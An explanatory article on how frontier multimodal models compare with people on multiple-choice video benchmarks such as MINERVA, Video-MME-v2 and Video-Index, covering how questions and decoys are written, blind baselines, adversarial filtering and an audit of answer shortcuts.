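# How frontier multimodal models compare with humans on multiple-choice questions about video, and where the gap is widest

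## What is being compared, and on what tests

Video question answering means answering questions about a video, such as how many passes came before a goal or why a character in a film drew a gun. Researchers use it to test multimodal models, which are AI systems that take in images, and sometimes sound, as well as text. In the multiple-choice form, each question has one right answer and several wrong ones, known as decoys. People answer the same questions, and the difference between the two scores is a rough measure of how far a model is from human ability on questions of that kind.

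In 2025, people were well ahead of models on *MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025), a test made of multi-step questions. People answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 66.2% correctly. By October 2026, models were ahead on at least one test. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported 55.0% for human volunteers and between 70.6% and 79.3% for three leading models that could use tools to search the video. The two results don't form a single trend, because part of the change comes from different questions and different people. Video-Index consists of questions that simpler systems had failed, and people score 37.5 points lower on it than on MINERVA.

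The first widely used video tests were much simpler. Around 2017, datasets such as Kinetics and Something-Something held clips of a few seconds, and a program had to name the action in each. Question-answering tests followed, also on short clips at first, including ActivityNet-QA in 2019 and NExT-QA in 2021. EgoSchema and Video-MME then widened the range of tasks and lengths. By 2024, LVBench used videos that average 68 minutes, and some in HourVideo last two hours. Large multimodal models made such tests practical, but Nagrani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models were already approaching human performance on the recent ones. Some researchers responded by writing questions that take several steps to answer. Song and colleagues counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years.

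### A question from MINERVA

One of the questions, about a basketball game, is how many times the ball changes hands during the play that takes a team called Pampanga to 52 points. The options are (a) 5, (b) 3, (c) 4, (d) 2 and (e) 1.

A person can move through the video until the scoreboard shows Pampanga reaching 52, then go back to the start of that play, which runs from 07:07 to 07:19. At 07:09 player number 8 passes to number 19. Two or three seconds later number 19 passes to a teammate, gets the ball back at about 07:13 and scores at 07:16. That makes three changes, so the answer is (b). The question's writer recorded these steps and their times in what Nagrani and colleagues call a reasoning trace. Every MINERVA question has one, and the traces average 92 words.

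Each step is easy for someone who knows basketball, but they have to find the right twelve seconds in a video of many minutes and watch closely enough to catch a quick hand-off. Other questions in the set add arithmetic or a hypothetical. One asks how long a woman in a cooking video would need to knead her dough at twice the speed. To answer it, a person has to time the kneading (89 seconds, from 01:11 to 02:40), halve the result and pick 45 seconds.

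### How a model arrives at an answer

A model usually receives a video as still images, or frames, taken at regular intervals. Gemini models use one frame per second by default, according to Google's *Video understanding* guide for developers. The total number of frames is called the frame budget. If 256 frames are spread evenly over 12 minutes, the average length of a MINERVA video, there is one frame every 2.8 seconds. That leaves about four frames for the whole play in the basketball question, so a hand-off can easily happen between two of them.

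The frames then have to become tokens, the units that a language model processes. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, sets out how this works in one of the models that took the MINERVA test:

1. A component called the vision encoder divides each frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers that represents the content of each square. It handles two consecutive frames together.
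2. A small network merges every four neighbouring squares into one token, which therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels.
3. The tokens go into the language model, in the same sequence as the words of the question.

A pair of 448 × 448 pixel frames takes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL received at most 768 frames on MINERVA, which would take about 98,000 tokens at that size. Testers therefore cannot supply every frame of a long video.

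The tokens also need to indicate the time of each frame, because many questions depend on when something happened. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the time in each token's position number. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that long videos made these numbers very large and sparse, which hurt the model's handling of such videos. Qwen3-VL, the successor model, instead puts a plain-text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each piece of video. Nagrani and colleagues likewise put timestamps between the frames they gave to models.

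The tests supply speech separately from the images, if at all. On MINERVA, the models received a transcript made by automatic speech recognition, with a timestamp every five seconds. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a larger test, supplied subtitles or transcripts to most models and the audio itself to those that accept it. Video-Index leaves out sound.

From this input, the model generates text one token at a time and ends with a choice. Nagrani and colleagues told the models to give an explanation and then a final option, and to guess if unsure. Asking for an explanation raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 46.5% to 51.2%, and adding a list of criteria for good reasoning to the instructions raised it to 53.5%. A program extracted the chosen option from the text. If it found none, it picked one of the five options at random, so the response still had a 20% chance of being marked correct.

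In the procedure described so far, called fixed input, the model gets one set of frames and has to answer from it. With tool use, the model can go back to the video, choose moments, zoom in and sample them more densely, which is much closer to what a person does with the basketball question. Google offers such a mode, called "agentic", for several recent Gemini models. On Video-Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with fixed input, about level with the volunteers, and 70.6% with tools.

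### Terms

- Accuracy is the share of questions with a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 66.2% on MINERVA means about 1,003 right answers out of 1,515.
- The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. It is 20% with MINERVA's five options and 12.5% with eight.
- The gap is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MINERVA it is 92.5 − 66.2 = 26.3 points. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Video-Index it is 55.0 − 79.3 = −24.3 points, and the minus sign means that the model is ahead.
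- Genre is the kind of video, such as tennis or short film. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap on MINERVA is 39 points for tennis and 21 for short films.
- A skill tag is a label for an ability that a question requires. The basketball question has four: counting, reading, temporal reasoning and event localization. One wrong answer can therefore pull down the averages for several skills.
- A 95% interval is a range around a measured score that allows for luck in the choice of questions. If researchers drew many fresh sets of questions and computed the range for each, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MINERVA the interval runs from about 63.8% to 68.6%.

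For an accuracy p (written as a fraction) on n questions, the 95% confidence interval is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Song and colleagues put the margin at about 5 points for 300 questions. For a genre with 60 questions and a score near 50%, it is about 13 points, so a difference of a few points between two small genres may well be noise. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MINERVA has almost seven questions per video, and a model will tend to miss several questions about the same hard video, so the true margins are probably somewhat wider.

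### The models

Nagrani and colleagues tested ten models in their main comparison, and four of them cover most of the range. Qwen2.5-VL, from Alibaba, and InternVideo2.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, have open weights, which means the developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Qwen2.5-VL comes in three sizes, and they tested the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, are proprietary, so outsiders can use them only through a company's service. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a "thinking" model, which generates intermediate reasoning before it responds.

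Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro and also led the work on the test where it came first, which is a reason to check the result against tests from other teams. A Gemini model also came first on *Video-MME-v2*, which a different team made.

Newer models have replaced all four. Alibaba has released Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, and OpenAI has released GPT-5 and later GPT-6 Astra. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and now uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its developer examples, while the Shanghai laboratory has released InternVL3.5. The older models are still useful for connecting one test with another. Qwen2.5-VL reached 38.9% on *Video-MME-v2*, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 66.1%. InternVideo2.5 scored 12.4% on Video-Index, below the average chance level of 29.7%, because the selection had excluded questions that other small models could answer, and the remaining questions were full of wrong answers that such models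 tend to choose.

### The three main tests

MINERVA, published in May 2025 by Nagrani and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, has 1,515 human-written questions about 223 videos. It is the best source on where the gap is widest because it reports both human and model accuracy for fourteen genres and thirteen skills.

The Video-MME Team released *Video-MME-v2* in April 2026, with 3,200 questions about 800 videos. It can help show whether the gap persists in models newer than those of 2025. Its questions come in groups of four, so scoring can also give credit for getting related questions right together.

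Song and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania, New York University and Princeton, published Video-Index in October 2026. They audited 115 existing benchmarks and selected 840 questions from 76 of them. Of the three papers, Video-Index covers the newest models and is the only one that let models use tools.

| | MINERVA | Video-MME-v2 | Video-Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,515 | 3,200 | 840 |
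| Videos | 223 | 800 | 840 |
| Options per question | 5 | 8 | varies |
| Chance level | 20% | 12.5% | 29.7% on average |
| Speech or sound for the models | transcript | subtitles, transcript or sound | none |
| People who answered | raters who had not written the questions | reviewers who had checked the questions | volunteers |
| Human accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% | 55.0% |

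## How the questions and the wrong answers are written

Each MINERVA question had to take several steps to answer, concern something visible and have one right answer that was not a matter of opinion. It was not supposed to be answerable from just a few frames, the transcript or general knowledge. Many online videos have too little going on for such questions, so Nagrani and colleagues first chose which kinds of video to use.

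### Choosing the videos

They searched YouTube and avoided videos with simple storylines, few changes of shot or a person talking to the camera most of the time. That left four broad groups, which the results divide into fourteen genres:

- Short films have a plot that runs through several events. The team left out mainstream films, because a model may know those from its training data.
- Sports and board games have rules, so a question can require people to apply the rules to what they see. Small actions and the positions of players or pieces also matter.
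- Lifestyle videos cover cooking, how-to, travel and animals. One step often leads to the next, as in a recipe, and travel videos shot from the traveller's viewpoint suit questions about space.
- Lectures in science and mathematics make up only 8% of the set, because it was hard to find any in which speech didn't dominate.

The videos last from under 2 minutes to 100 minutes.

### From a video to a finished question

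Two raters watched each video and independently wrote five questions apiece. All the raters were native English speakers with graduate degrees, and those who wrote about basketball had to know the rules. If the raters wrote all ten questions for each of the 223 videos, they produced 2,230, and about a third did not make it into the final set of 1,515.

For each question, the rater also wrote the right answer, four decoys and a reasoning trace, and chose at least two skill tags. Nagrani and colleagues' guidelines told raters that a person who skips one step of the trace should be unable to reach the answer. The traces have four timestamps on average, and the team removed questions with traces of under 20 words. The conference version of the paper adds 4,065 easier sub-questions, about 2.7 for each question. Each sub-question typically covers one step and lists the earlier steps it depends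 on.

A second rater then checked whether the question was complex enough and suggested changes, and a senior reviewer made the final edits. The team dropped the second rater's check once the writers were proficient. Finally, the team removed questions that several text-only models could answer.

Some questions contain errors. One physics question asks for "the magnitude of the gravitational force of the moon". The intended value is 1.62, which the person multiplies by a distance of 5 to get 8.1. But 1.62 m/s² is an acceleration, and calculating a force from it requires a mass. Someone who knows physics may well hesitate, although no other option fits better.

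### The thirteen skill tags

Nagrani and colleagues define only four of the tags: reading, listening, numerical reasoning and counterfactual reasoning. The definitions given here for the other nine are based on the ordinary meanings of their names.

| Skill tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | working out the order, timing or length of events |
| Counting | counting objects, people or repeated actions |
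| Cause and effect | finding what made something happen, or what it led to |
| Goal reasoning | working out what someone is trying to achieve |
| Situational awareness | understanding what is going on in a scene as a whole |
| Event occurrence | establishing that something happens, and when |
| State changes | noticing how a person or thing differs from before |
| Reading | reading text on the screen |
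| Listening | picking out a detail from the soundtrack |
| Spatial perception | judging where things are in relation to each other |
| Numerical reasoning | any mathematics other than counting |
| Object recognition | identifying a thing |
| Counterfactual reasoning | answering a "what if" question that has an objective answer |

The tags overlap heavily. Almost every question needs temporal reasoning and object recognition, so the score for either is close to the score for the whole test. The boundaries between tags are also partly subjective. The basketball question about Pampanga has the tag "event localization", which isn't on the list and is presumably another name for event occurrence. *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026), a successor with first-person kitchen videos, gave its raters a list of twelve skills that adds action recognition and leaves out listening and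 situational awareness.

### Rules for decoys

A multiple-choice question is only as hard as its wrong answers make it. "What colour was the car?" is easy if the other four options are animals. The guidelines from Nagrani and colleagues therefore include rules for decoys, each of which closes off a way of guessing:

- Decoys should differ from one another. If they were all variations on one idea, the options would narrow down what to look for in the video.
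- They should be about as long as the right answer. Writers tend to word the right answer more carefully, which can make the longest option a good guess.
- They should be possible and plausible. If common sense rules out two of the five options, a guess succeeds one time in three instead of one in five.
- They should not make the question easy for someone who hasn't watched the video. That could happen if only one option matched a detail in the question.

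One question about a short film is why a gravedigger pulls a gun on a man in a khaki suit. The options are to save his parents, the strangers, his children, himself or his enemies. Their length doesn't hint at the answer, but "his enemies" is easy to rule out because people rarely draw a gun to save their enemies.

The right answer is harder to hide when the options are numbers. In five numerical questions that the MINERVA paper and its supplement print with their options, the right answer is always the middle value. For example, it is 3 passes when the options run from 1 to 5, and 9 hearts when they run from 7 to 11. This can easily happen when a writer starts from the right number and adds wrong ones just above and below it. Five examples are too few to show that the whole set has this pattern, and text-only models score close to chance on MINERVA, so the pattern doesn't seem to help them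 much. Still, a rule that the right number should sometimes be the highest or lowest would be easy to adopt.

### Four linked questions per video

The videos in *Video-MME-v2* average 10.4 minutes. Twelve annotators and 50 reviewers spent more than 3,300 hours on the benchmark, or about an hour per question. At least two reviewers checked each video, and any question that changed went through the checks again.

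The four questions about each video form one of two kinds of group. A consistency group tests a single ability in different ways. For a fitness video, one question might be about the order of the exercises in the whole session and another about the order of the movements within one exercise. In one published group, which tests visual recognition, the questions are about the colour of an assassin's cloak, the animal a monster is based on, the colour of a man's eyes and the weapons in a fight on an ice field. A model can guess one of these answers correctly, but it is unlikely to guess all four.

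The questions in a coherence group follow a chain of reasoning. If a character fakes their own death, for example, the first question would be about the visible signs of death, the second about details that don't fit, the third about the purpose of the deception and the fourth about the conclusion. The questions seem to work as intended, since the accuracy of five models fell steadily from the first question to the fourth in coherence groups and stayed roughly level in consistency groups. The test's group scoring relies on this structure.

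Each group belongs to one of more than 30 task types, whereas a MINERVA question has several tags. A single label makes results easier to report, but a question may still require other abilities. One group about a basketball game between the Suns and the Lakers tests temporal reasoning, but three of its questions are about what happened "when the score was 113:114", so a model that can't read the scoreboard will have trouble with all three.

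The questions generally have eight options of similar average length. At least one wrong option has to fit part of the evidence but contradict a key detail. In the basketball group, one question is why a Lakers player went to the free-throw line. Two of the options differ only in whether the Suns had more or fewer than five players on the court. To choose between them, a person must have counted the players or followed the referee's decision. But a practised test-taker who sees such a pair may suspect that one of the two is the answer, which would improve the odds of a guess from one in eight to one in two.

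Not every question has eight options. A published question about a shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of several shells, has only three: yes, no and "cannot be determined". If many questions have fewer than eight options, the true chance level is somewhat above 12.5%.

### People or models as writers

Writing questions by hand is slow, so some researchers use models for most of it. For *Neptune*, Nagrani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used models to describe each video in detail and then to write questions, with right and wrong answers, from the descriptions. People only checked and corrected the results, which almost halved their working time. The set has 3,268 questions about 2,405 videos, far more videos than MINERVA covers.

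The decoys can be less convincing. One of the set's sample questions is about the direct cause of a football team's victory. The right answer, a penalty kick by a named player in the 91st minute, stands out because it is the only option with a name and a time. The decoys include the team's superior skill, the opponents' poor performance and the crowd's support. Another decoy, the referee's decision to award a penalty, is arguably also true.

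Machine-written questions will also tend to be about things that models already notice, which would make the gap between models and humans look smaller than it is. If a model's description of a video leaves out a quick hand-off between two players, no question will cover it, and the human checkers correct questions rather than add missing ones. MINERVA avoids this by using people throughout. *Video-MME-v2* uses models to draft the wrong answers and annotators to rewrite them in detail. This seems a reasonable compromise, since thinking up seven wrong answers is tedious and the annotators still decide which ones to keep.

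### Five options or eight

The same difference in knowledge produces a slightly larger gap in accuracy with eight options than with five, because random guesses are less likely to be right. Suppose people know the answer to 90% of the questions, a model knows the answer to 50%, and both guess at random on the rest. If k is the share they know and n is the number of options, their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. With five options, people score 92% and the model 60%, a gap of 32 points. With eight, they score 91.3% and 56.3%, a gap of 35 points.

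The benefit of adding options depends on how plausible the decoys are. Three extra options that nobody would choose don't make guessing any harder, and they still take time to write and read, so five good options are probably better than eight of uneven quality.

*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) uses questions, in the languages of 18 regions, that call for a short written answer instead of a choice between options. This removes lucky guesses and the need for wrong options, but unlike multiple choice, it requires a judge to decide whether "a clay pot" and "an earthen vessel" are the same answer. The judge was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores depend on its judgement.

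### Recent videos or familiar ones

If a video, or text about it, was in a model's training data, the model could answer questions from memory. The Video-MME Team tried to prevent this by choosing mostly recent videos for *Video-MME-v2*. Over 80% date from 2025 or later, and nearly 40% from after October 2025. The team also excluded classic films, television programmes and the best-known work of top influencers.

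This protection wears off. Models trained in late 2026 can have seen videos from 2025, so a rise in scores between generations of models may be partly due to memory. The team also preferred videos with many views, as a sign of quality, and half of the videos have more than about 355,000 views. People write about popular videos, so an obscure short film from 2015 might be safer than a famous game from last month. For example, an unusual free throw at the end of a close professional basketball game is the sort of thing match reports describe, and a model could learn about it there without seeing a single frame.

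### How these choices affect the gap

MINERVA favors videos with little talking, which probably widens the gap. Language models are good with text, and when a lecturer explains everything aloud, much of the answer is in the transcript. Leaving out such videos removes questions on which models would do well. That makes sense for a test of vision, but MINERVA's 26-point gap is therefore not an estimate of the gap on typical YouTube videos.

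Requiring several steps also magnifies small differences in accuracy. MINERVA has an average of 2.7 sub-questions per question. If every step must be right, a person who gets each one right 97% of the time would answer about 92% of questions correctly (0.97^2.7), and a model that gets each one right 86% of the time would answer about 67% correctly. These figures are close to the actual scores of people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of 11 percentage points per step could be enough to produce the whole gap. The calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores lucky guesses and assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, but it suggests that the model was often one mistake away from the right answer.

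How a team revises its draft questions also matters. For *Minerva-Ego*, fresh raters tried to answer the questions, and a third group reviewed the ones they got wrong and changed them where necessary. This is good practice, because a question that careful people miss is often faulty. But it also removes some questions that are merely hard for people, and there was no similar review of questions that were hard for models.

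*Video-MME-v2*, by contrast, tested its questions on models, including Gemini 3 Pro, during writing. The annotators looked for unclear wording, weak decoys and questions that a model could answer from text alone, and revised the questions until they were hard enough. Some of those revisions will have targeted questions that were easy for Gemini 3 Pro, which can lower its score relative to people's.

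In a hypothetical set of 1,000 draft questions, people answer 950 correctly and models A and B each answer 600 correctly, with unrelated mistakes. The question writers test only model A and drop 200 of the questions it gets right. A answers 400 of the remaining 800 correctly, or 50%, while B still scores about 60% and people about 95%. A's gap with people has grown from 35 points to 45, although its ability hasn't changed. Real models share many mistakes, so B's score would fall somewhat too.

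In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 18 older text models. They used one model at a time to filter out the questions that were easy for it, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The model used as the filter usually lost the most accuracy and fell several places in the ranking. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which people disagreed. Something similar may help to explain the low human score on Video-Index.

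The evidence is thinner for questions that people write while testing them on a model, which is closer to what the Video-MME Team did. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect there, but they had only two models used this way to compare and drew no firm conclusion. The Video-MME Team also didn't require every question to be one that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest accuracy of any model, 5 points above Gemini 3 Flash in second place, so any penalty was too small to change its rank. But the measured gap between it and people may still be a few points too wide. A team could check this by writing some questions without any model's help and comparing the scores on the two sets.

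## Checking that a question cannot be answered without watching

Suppose people who watch the videos score 92% on a five-option test, while a model can answer half of the questions from the images and has to guess the rest. If it guesses at random, it gets a fifth of the rest right, so it scores 60% and the gap is 32 points. If the wording of the options helps it guess right two times in five, it scores 70% and the gap is only 22 points, although it still answers only half of the questions from the images.

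A model's accuracy is v + (1 − v) × g, where v is the share of questions it can answer from the video and g is its success rate when it guesses. Shortcuts raise g above chance. They help people much less, because people who have watched the video need to guess on few questions.

Researchers measure how far the text alone can raise g by running a blind baseline, in which a model gets the question and options but no images.

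### Blind baselines on MINERVA

Nagrani and colleagues tested four models without the video, both with and without the transcript. The four included GPT-4o from OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 handles only text, so it has no score with images.

| Accuracy on MINERVA (%) | Question and options | Plus transcript | Plus transcript and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 29.2 | 45.5 |
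| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.0 | 28.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.9 | 23.2 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.5 | 22.5 | – |

Random guessing gives 20%, and with 1,515 questions luck can move a score at that level by about 2 points either way. Without the transcript, only Gemini 2.0 Flash beat chance, and barely. Adding the transcript helped more, especially for GPT-4o, which scored 9 points above chance. That isn't always a fault, since some questions require a detail from the soundtrack, which people can hear too. But MINERVA's guidelines called for questions about something visible that could not be answered from the transcript, and a few questions evidently did not meet that requirement.

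The blind test did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the best score on MINERVA, but the formula gives a rough estimate of how much guessing from text could have raised that score. If Gemini 2.5 Pro guesses correctly from the transcript 29% of the time, as GPT-4o does, then its 66.2% corresponds to a v of about 52%. With purely random guesses it would have scored 62%, and the gap with humans would be about 31 points instead of 26. If it can guess 40% from text, the gap would be about 38 points. Both gap estimates assume that the guessable questions are no easier or harder to answer from the images than the others.

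### Filtering out guessable questions

The low blind scores partly reflect how the questions were selected. Nagrani and colleagues had used DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and a Gemini Flash model to help remove guessable questions, a step known as adversarial filtering. The blind test used largely the same models.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly without the video lowers their text-only scores even when the text contains no hints. If four models guess at random among five options, dropping every question that at least three of them get right removes 2.7% of the questions on average. If the models then repeat the same guesses, each scores about 18.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected by chance.

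On MINERVA the effect is probably small, because Nagrani and colleagues found very few guessable questions. If they removed 50 and a model had got every one right, its blind score before filtering would have been only 2 or 3 points higher. A bigger concern is that the filter offers little protection against models that guess better than these four.

Requiring several models to agree avoids discarding hard questions that one model got right by luck. A filter that relied on a single model guessing at random would discard a fifth of all sound five-option questions.

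Song and colleagues filtered the questions for Video-Index with single models, at a much larger scale. They dropped every question that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, could answer from the text, the options or one frame. They also dropped questions that a smaller version could answer from 32 frames, in order or shuffled. Together these steps removed 76% of the distinct questions. However, dropping questions that a small model can answer from frames in the right order only makes the test harder and doesn't close a shortcut.

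The effect of filtering on blind scores is much clearer in Video-Index, where ten models given only the text averaged 6%, far below chance. A blind score below chance is therefore a sign of filtering, and it is weak evidence of how well a new model would answer the questions without the video.

### Five levels of attack

Before building Video-Index, Song and colleagues checked 115 existing benchmarks for shortcuts. All are in English, use multiple choice and don't require sound. MINERVA is not among them, but Video-MME, *Video-MME-v2* and Neptune are. The team took a sample of 300 questions from each benchmark, or all of them if there were fewer, and had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer them with 32 frames. This is the reference score. They then had "attackers", which are mostly other models or the same model with less to go on, try the same questions at five levels:

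1. **Options.** Claude Opus 5 gets the answer options without the question. A second attacker always picks the position where the right answer occurs most often.
2. **Text.** Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each get the question and the options.
3. **Other items.** The attackers get other questions from the benchmark together with their answers. One copies the answer to an almost identical earlier question. Another gives a small language model the eight most similar questions as examples, and a third is a simple statistical model that learns to predict the right letter from the wording.
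4. **One frame or captions.** Gemini 3.5 Flash gets the middle frame. Claude Opus 5 gets 32 one-sentence captions from a model that described each frame separately and never had the question.
5. **Order.** Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B get 32 frames in random order or, in a separate run, frames from only a tenth of the video.

The exploitability of a benchmark at a given level is the accuracy of the best attacker up to that level, minus chance:

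ε = max(attacker accuracy) − c

Here c is the chance level. The benchmark "breaks" at the first level where ε ≥ s* − c − δ, with s* as the reference score and δ as a 5-point tolerance for sampling error. Because c is subtracted on both sides, it cancels, so the benchmark breaks once some attacker scores no more than 5 points below the model that had the video.

In ExAct, for example, models choose the right expert comment on a physical skill from five options, so c is 20%. Given only the options, without the question or the video, Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of 300 questions correctly. That is 80%, about 11 points above the reference score of 69.2%, and it puts ε at 60 points. The threshold is 69.2 − 20 − 5 = 44.2 points, and ε is above it, so ExAct breaks at the first level.

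One ExAct question, about a basketball shot, makes this less surprising. Four of the options say what "the player" should do and give a reason, while the correct one says "the participant" and gives no reason. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 38% on ExAct when given the question and options without the video, so a blind baseline from a weak model can miss a leak that a stronger model finds.

### Where the benchmarks break

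Some attacks are not fair tests of some benchmarks. A knowledge test may legitimately include questions that a well-informed reader can answer without the video, and an object recognition test is not meant to measure understanding of frame order. Song and colleagues therefore recounted, excluding blind readers for the 32 benchmarks on reasoning and knowledge and counting the order attacks only for the 18 benchmarks on time.

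| First level at which a benchmark breaks | All attacks | Attacks that match the benchmark's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 17 | 17 |
| Text | 13 | 6 |
| Other items | 5 | 6 |
| One frame or captions | 27 | 33 |
| Order | 15 | 0 |
| None | 38 | 53 |

With all attacks, 35 benchmarks break before any attacker gets an image. In the second count, 29 do, so tests that reward knowledge can't explain most of these breaks. The most extreme case is VAU-Bench, a test about unusual events in videos. A blind reader scored 96% on it, while a model given 32 frames scored 94%.

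The wording that gives away an answer is often easy to spot afterwards. One MMR-V question asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are generic phrases about ratings, technology or the workplace, and both blind readers picked the eleventh, which names an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*.

Models may also benefit from text options in subtler ways. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that language models often choose the most "central" option, the one with the most in common with the others. This works well if the writer made the decoys by changing details of the right answer, which is a good reason for MINERVA's rule that decoys should differ from one another.

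Chakraborty and colleagues then replaced the text options with frames in a task that asked models to choose what happens just before or after a given action in a short clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by more than 40 points. The loss of verbal hints does not explain the whole fall, and the team does not claim that it does. The new questions were also harder because the decoys included the right frames in reverse order, so the model had to notice which way the action ran.

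The third level matters less for comparisons with people. TimeScope, for instance, asks the same question about two videos of different lengths (what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee), with the same options and the same answer. A model can exploit this repetition only if it has seen the other questions and their answers, and it normally answers each question separately. The repetition becomes a risk when a developer trains a model on part of the benchmark, or on another benchmark with the same questions. Two of the 115 benchmarks, PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI, share 191 of the sampled questions.

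A break at the fourth level is a less serious fault than the name "shortcut" suggests. Captions came within 5 points of the reference on 23 of the 78 benchmarks that reached this level with complete results, while a single frame did so on only 8. But 32 captions in the right order convey much of what happens in a video. One question in NExT-QA is why a blade stopped moving. The captions mention a man with a small drone in a garden but no baby, lady or girl, the subjects of three of the wrong answers, and that is enough to choose "the man stopped it". Writing the captions still required looking at the video, so a benchmark that breaks at this level does test vision, though perhaps not the perception of movement.

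### Shuffled frames

Song and colleagues have complete results on 51 benchmarks for tests that disrupt the order of video frames. Models kept a median of 96% of the accuracy they had with the whole video in order when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they saw frames from only a tenth of the video.

Guessing accounts for part of the 96%. A model that falls from 50% to 48% on a four-option test has kept 96% of its accuracy but only 92% of its margin above chance. A model that guesses at random keeps 100% of its accuracy whatever happens to the frames. A model can also work out the order of some frames from their content, such as the scoreboard in a basketball game.

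Above all, many questions do not depend on the order of the frames. The colour of a cloak, for example, is the same in any frame. A high score with shuffled frames is a fault only if the question is meant to test order. All 15 benchmarks that fail at the order level are outside the group on time, so the second count includes none of them.

On six of 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test reasoning about time, models kept more than 90% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. One question in MVBench, a test that covers many skills, is what a person will do next, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got it right with the frames in random order. Seven of the 15 benchmarks had shown no faults in the checks before this one, and on six of those seven, models lost at least a quarter of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. On TVBench, accuracy fell from 63% to about 30%, which is no better than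 chance.

### Are newer tests worse?

Models can do well without seeing any image on 19% of the benchmarks released through 2024, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that the increase is due to language models, which researchers now use to write or revise questions. A model's phrasing can leave patterns that another model can detect.

The explanation is plausible, but the rise itself could be due to chance. The older group has only 26 benchmarks, and 5 of them break early, compared with 30 of the 89 in the newer group. If both groups are treated as random samples, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18. Song and colleagues still find a rise when they change the tolerance or use Claude Opus 5 as the reference, but those recounts use the same 26 older benchmarks, so they can't rule out chance.

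Neptune, with its machine-written questions, fits the explanation, although it dates from 2024. Blind readers now score 72% on it.

### Blind scores on well-known tests

The audit's appendix gives blind scores for several tests that researchers often use to compare models. For some of these tests, two tables give different scores.

| | Chance (%) | Blind (%) | With 32 frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
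| Neptune | 20 | 72 | 81 |
| EgoSchema | 20 | 39 or 57 | 77 |
| Video-MME | 25 | 52 or 57 | 70 |
| LVBench | 25 | 29 or 37 | 46 |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 13 | 19 or 29 | 36 |

On Video-MME, a model can get more than half of the questions right without the video, and the frames add only 13 to 18 points. A small gap between models and people on that test would therefore be weak evidence that models watch videos almost as well as people do.

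A model can get a question right without the frames and wrong with them, so the blind score is not just a part of the full score. Among 289 Video-MME questions that the same model answered both ways, it got 85 right only with the frames and 31 right only without them. Some of the 31 were presumably lucky guesses, and in others the frames may have misled the model.

*Video-MME-v2* is harder to guess, as intended, but how much harder depends on which blind score is correct. People score 94.9% on it and Gemini 3 Pro scores 66.1%, a gap of 28.8 points. If Gemini 3 Pro guesses as well as the blind readers in the audit, the formula implies that replacing its guesses with random ones would widen the gap to about 32 points for a blind score of 19%, or about 37 for one of 29%. Shortcuts would then hide between 3 and 8 points, much less than the measured gap.

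### How far to trust the audit

A benchmark can also break because the reference model did badly. LongTimeScope, a test with very long videos, breaks at the options level. Random guessing scores 17% on it, and the reference model scored only 19% even with 128 frames, so an attacker that guessed at random would already be within 5 points. But Claude Opus 5 improved from 28% with 32 frames to 45% with 600, which would be very unlikely if the images were irrelevant. When Claude Opus 5 is the reference for every benchmark, the number of benchmarks that break before any image is shown falls from 35 to 31, and the number that survive rises from 38 to 48.

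The number of benchmarks that survive all attacks depends even more on the tolerance. At 3 points, 45 survive, and at 8 points only 19 do. Many benchmarks are evidently near the cutoff, so the sizes of the differences are more informative than the labels "broken" and "unbroken".

Surviving the audit shows only that these attacks failed. A stronger model may find hints that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash missed, and measured exploitability can only rise as researchers try more attackers. The audit also leaves out sound, subtitles and transcripts. The transcript was the most useful shortcut on MINERVA, so a benchmark that gives models a transcript could pass all five levels and still have a serious leak.

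### What to ask before trusting a reported gap

- **Did the model in the comparison take a blind test itself?** A weaker model's blind score can be far too low, as on ExAct. The blind test should include the transcript if the model normally gets one.
- **Did any blind reader stay out of the filtering?** If the authors used every blind reader to remove questions, the low scores are partly their own doing.
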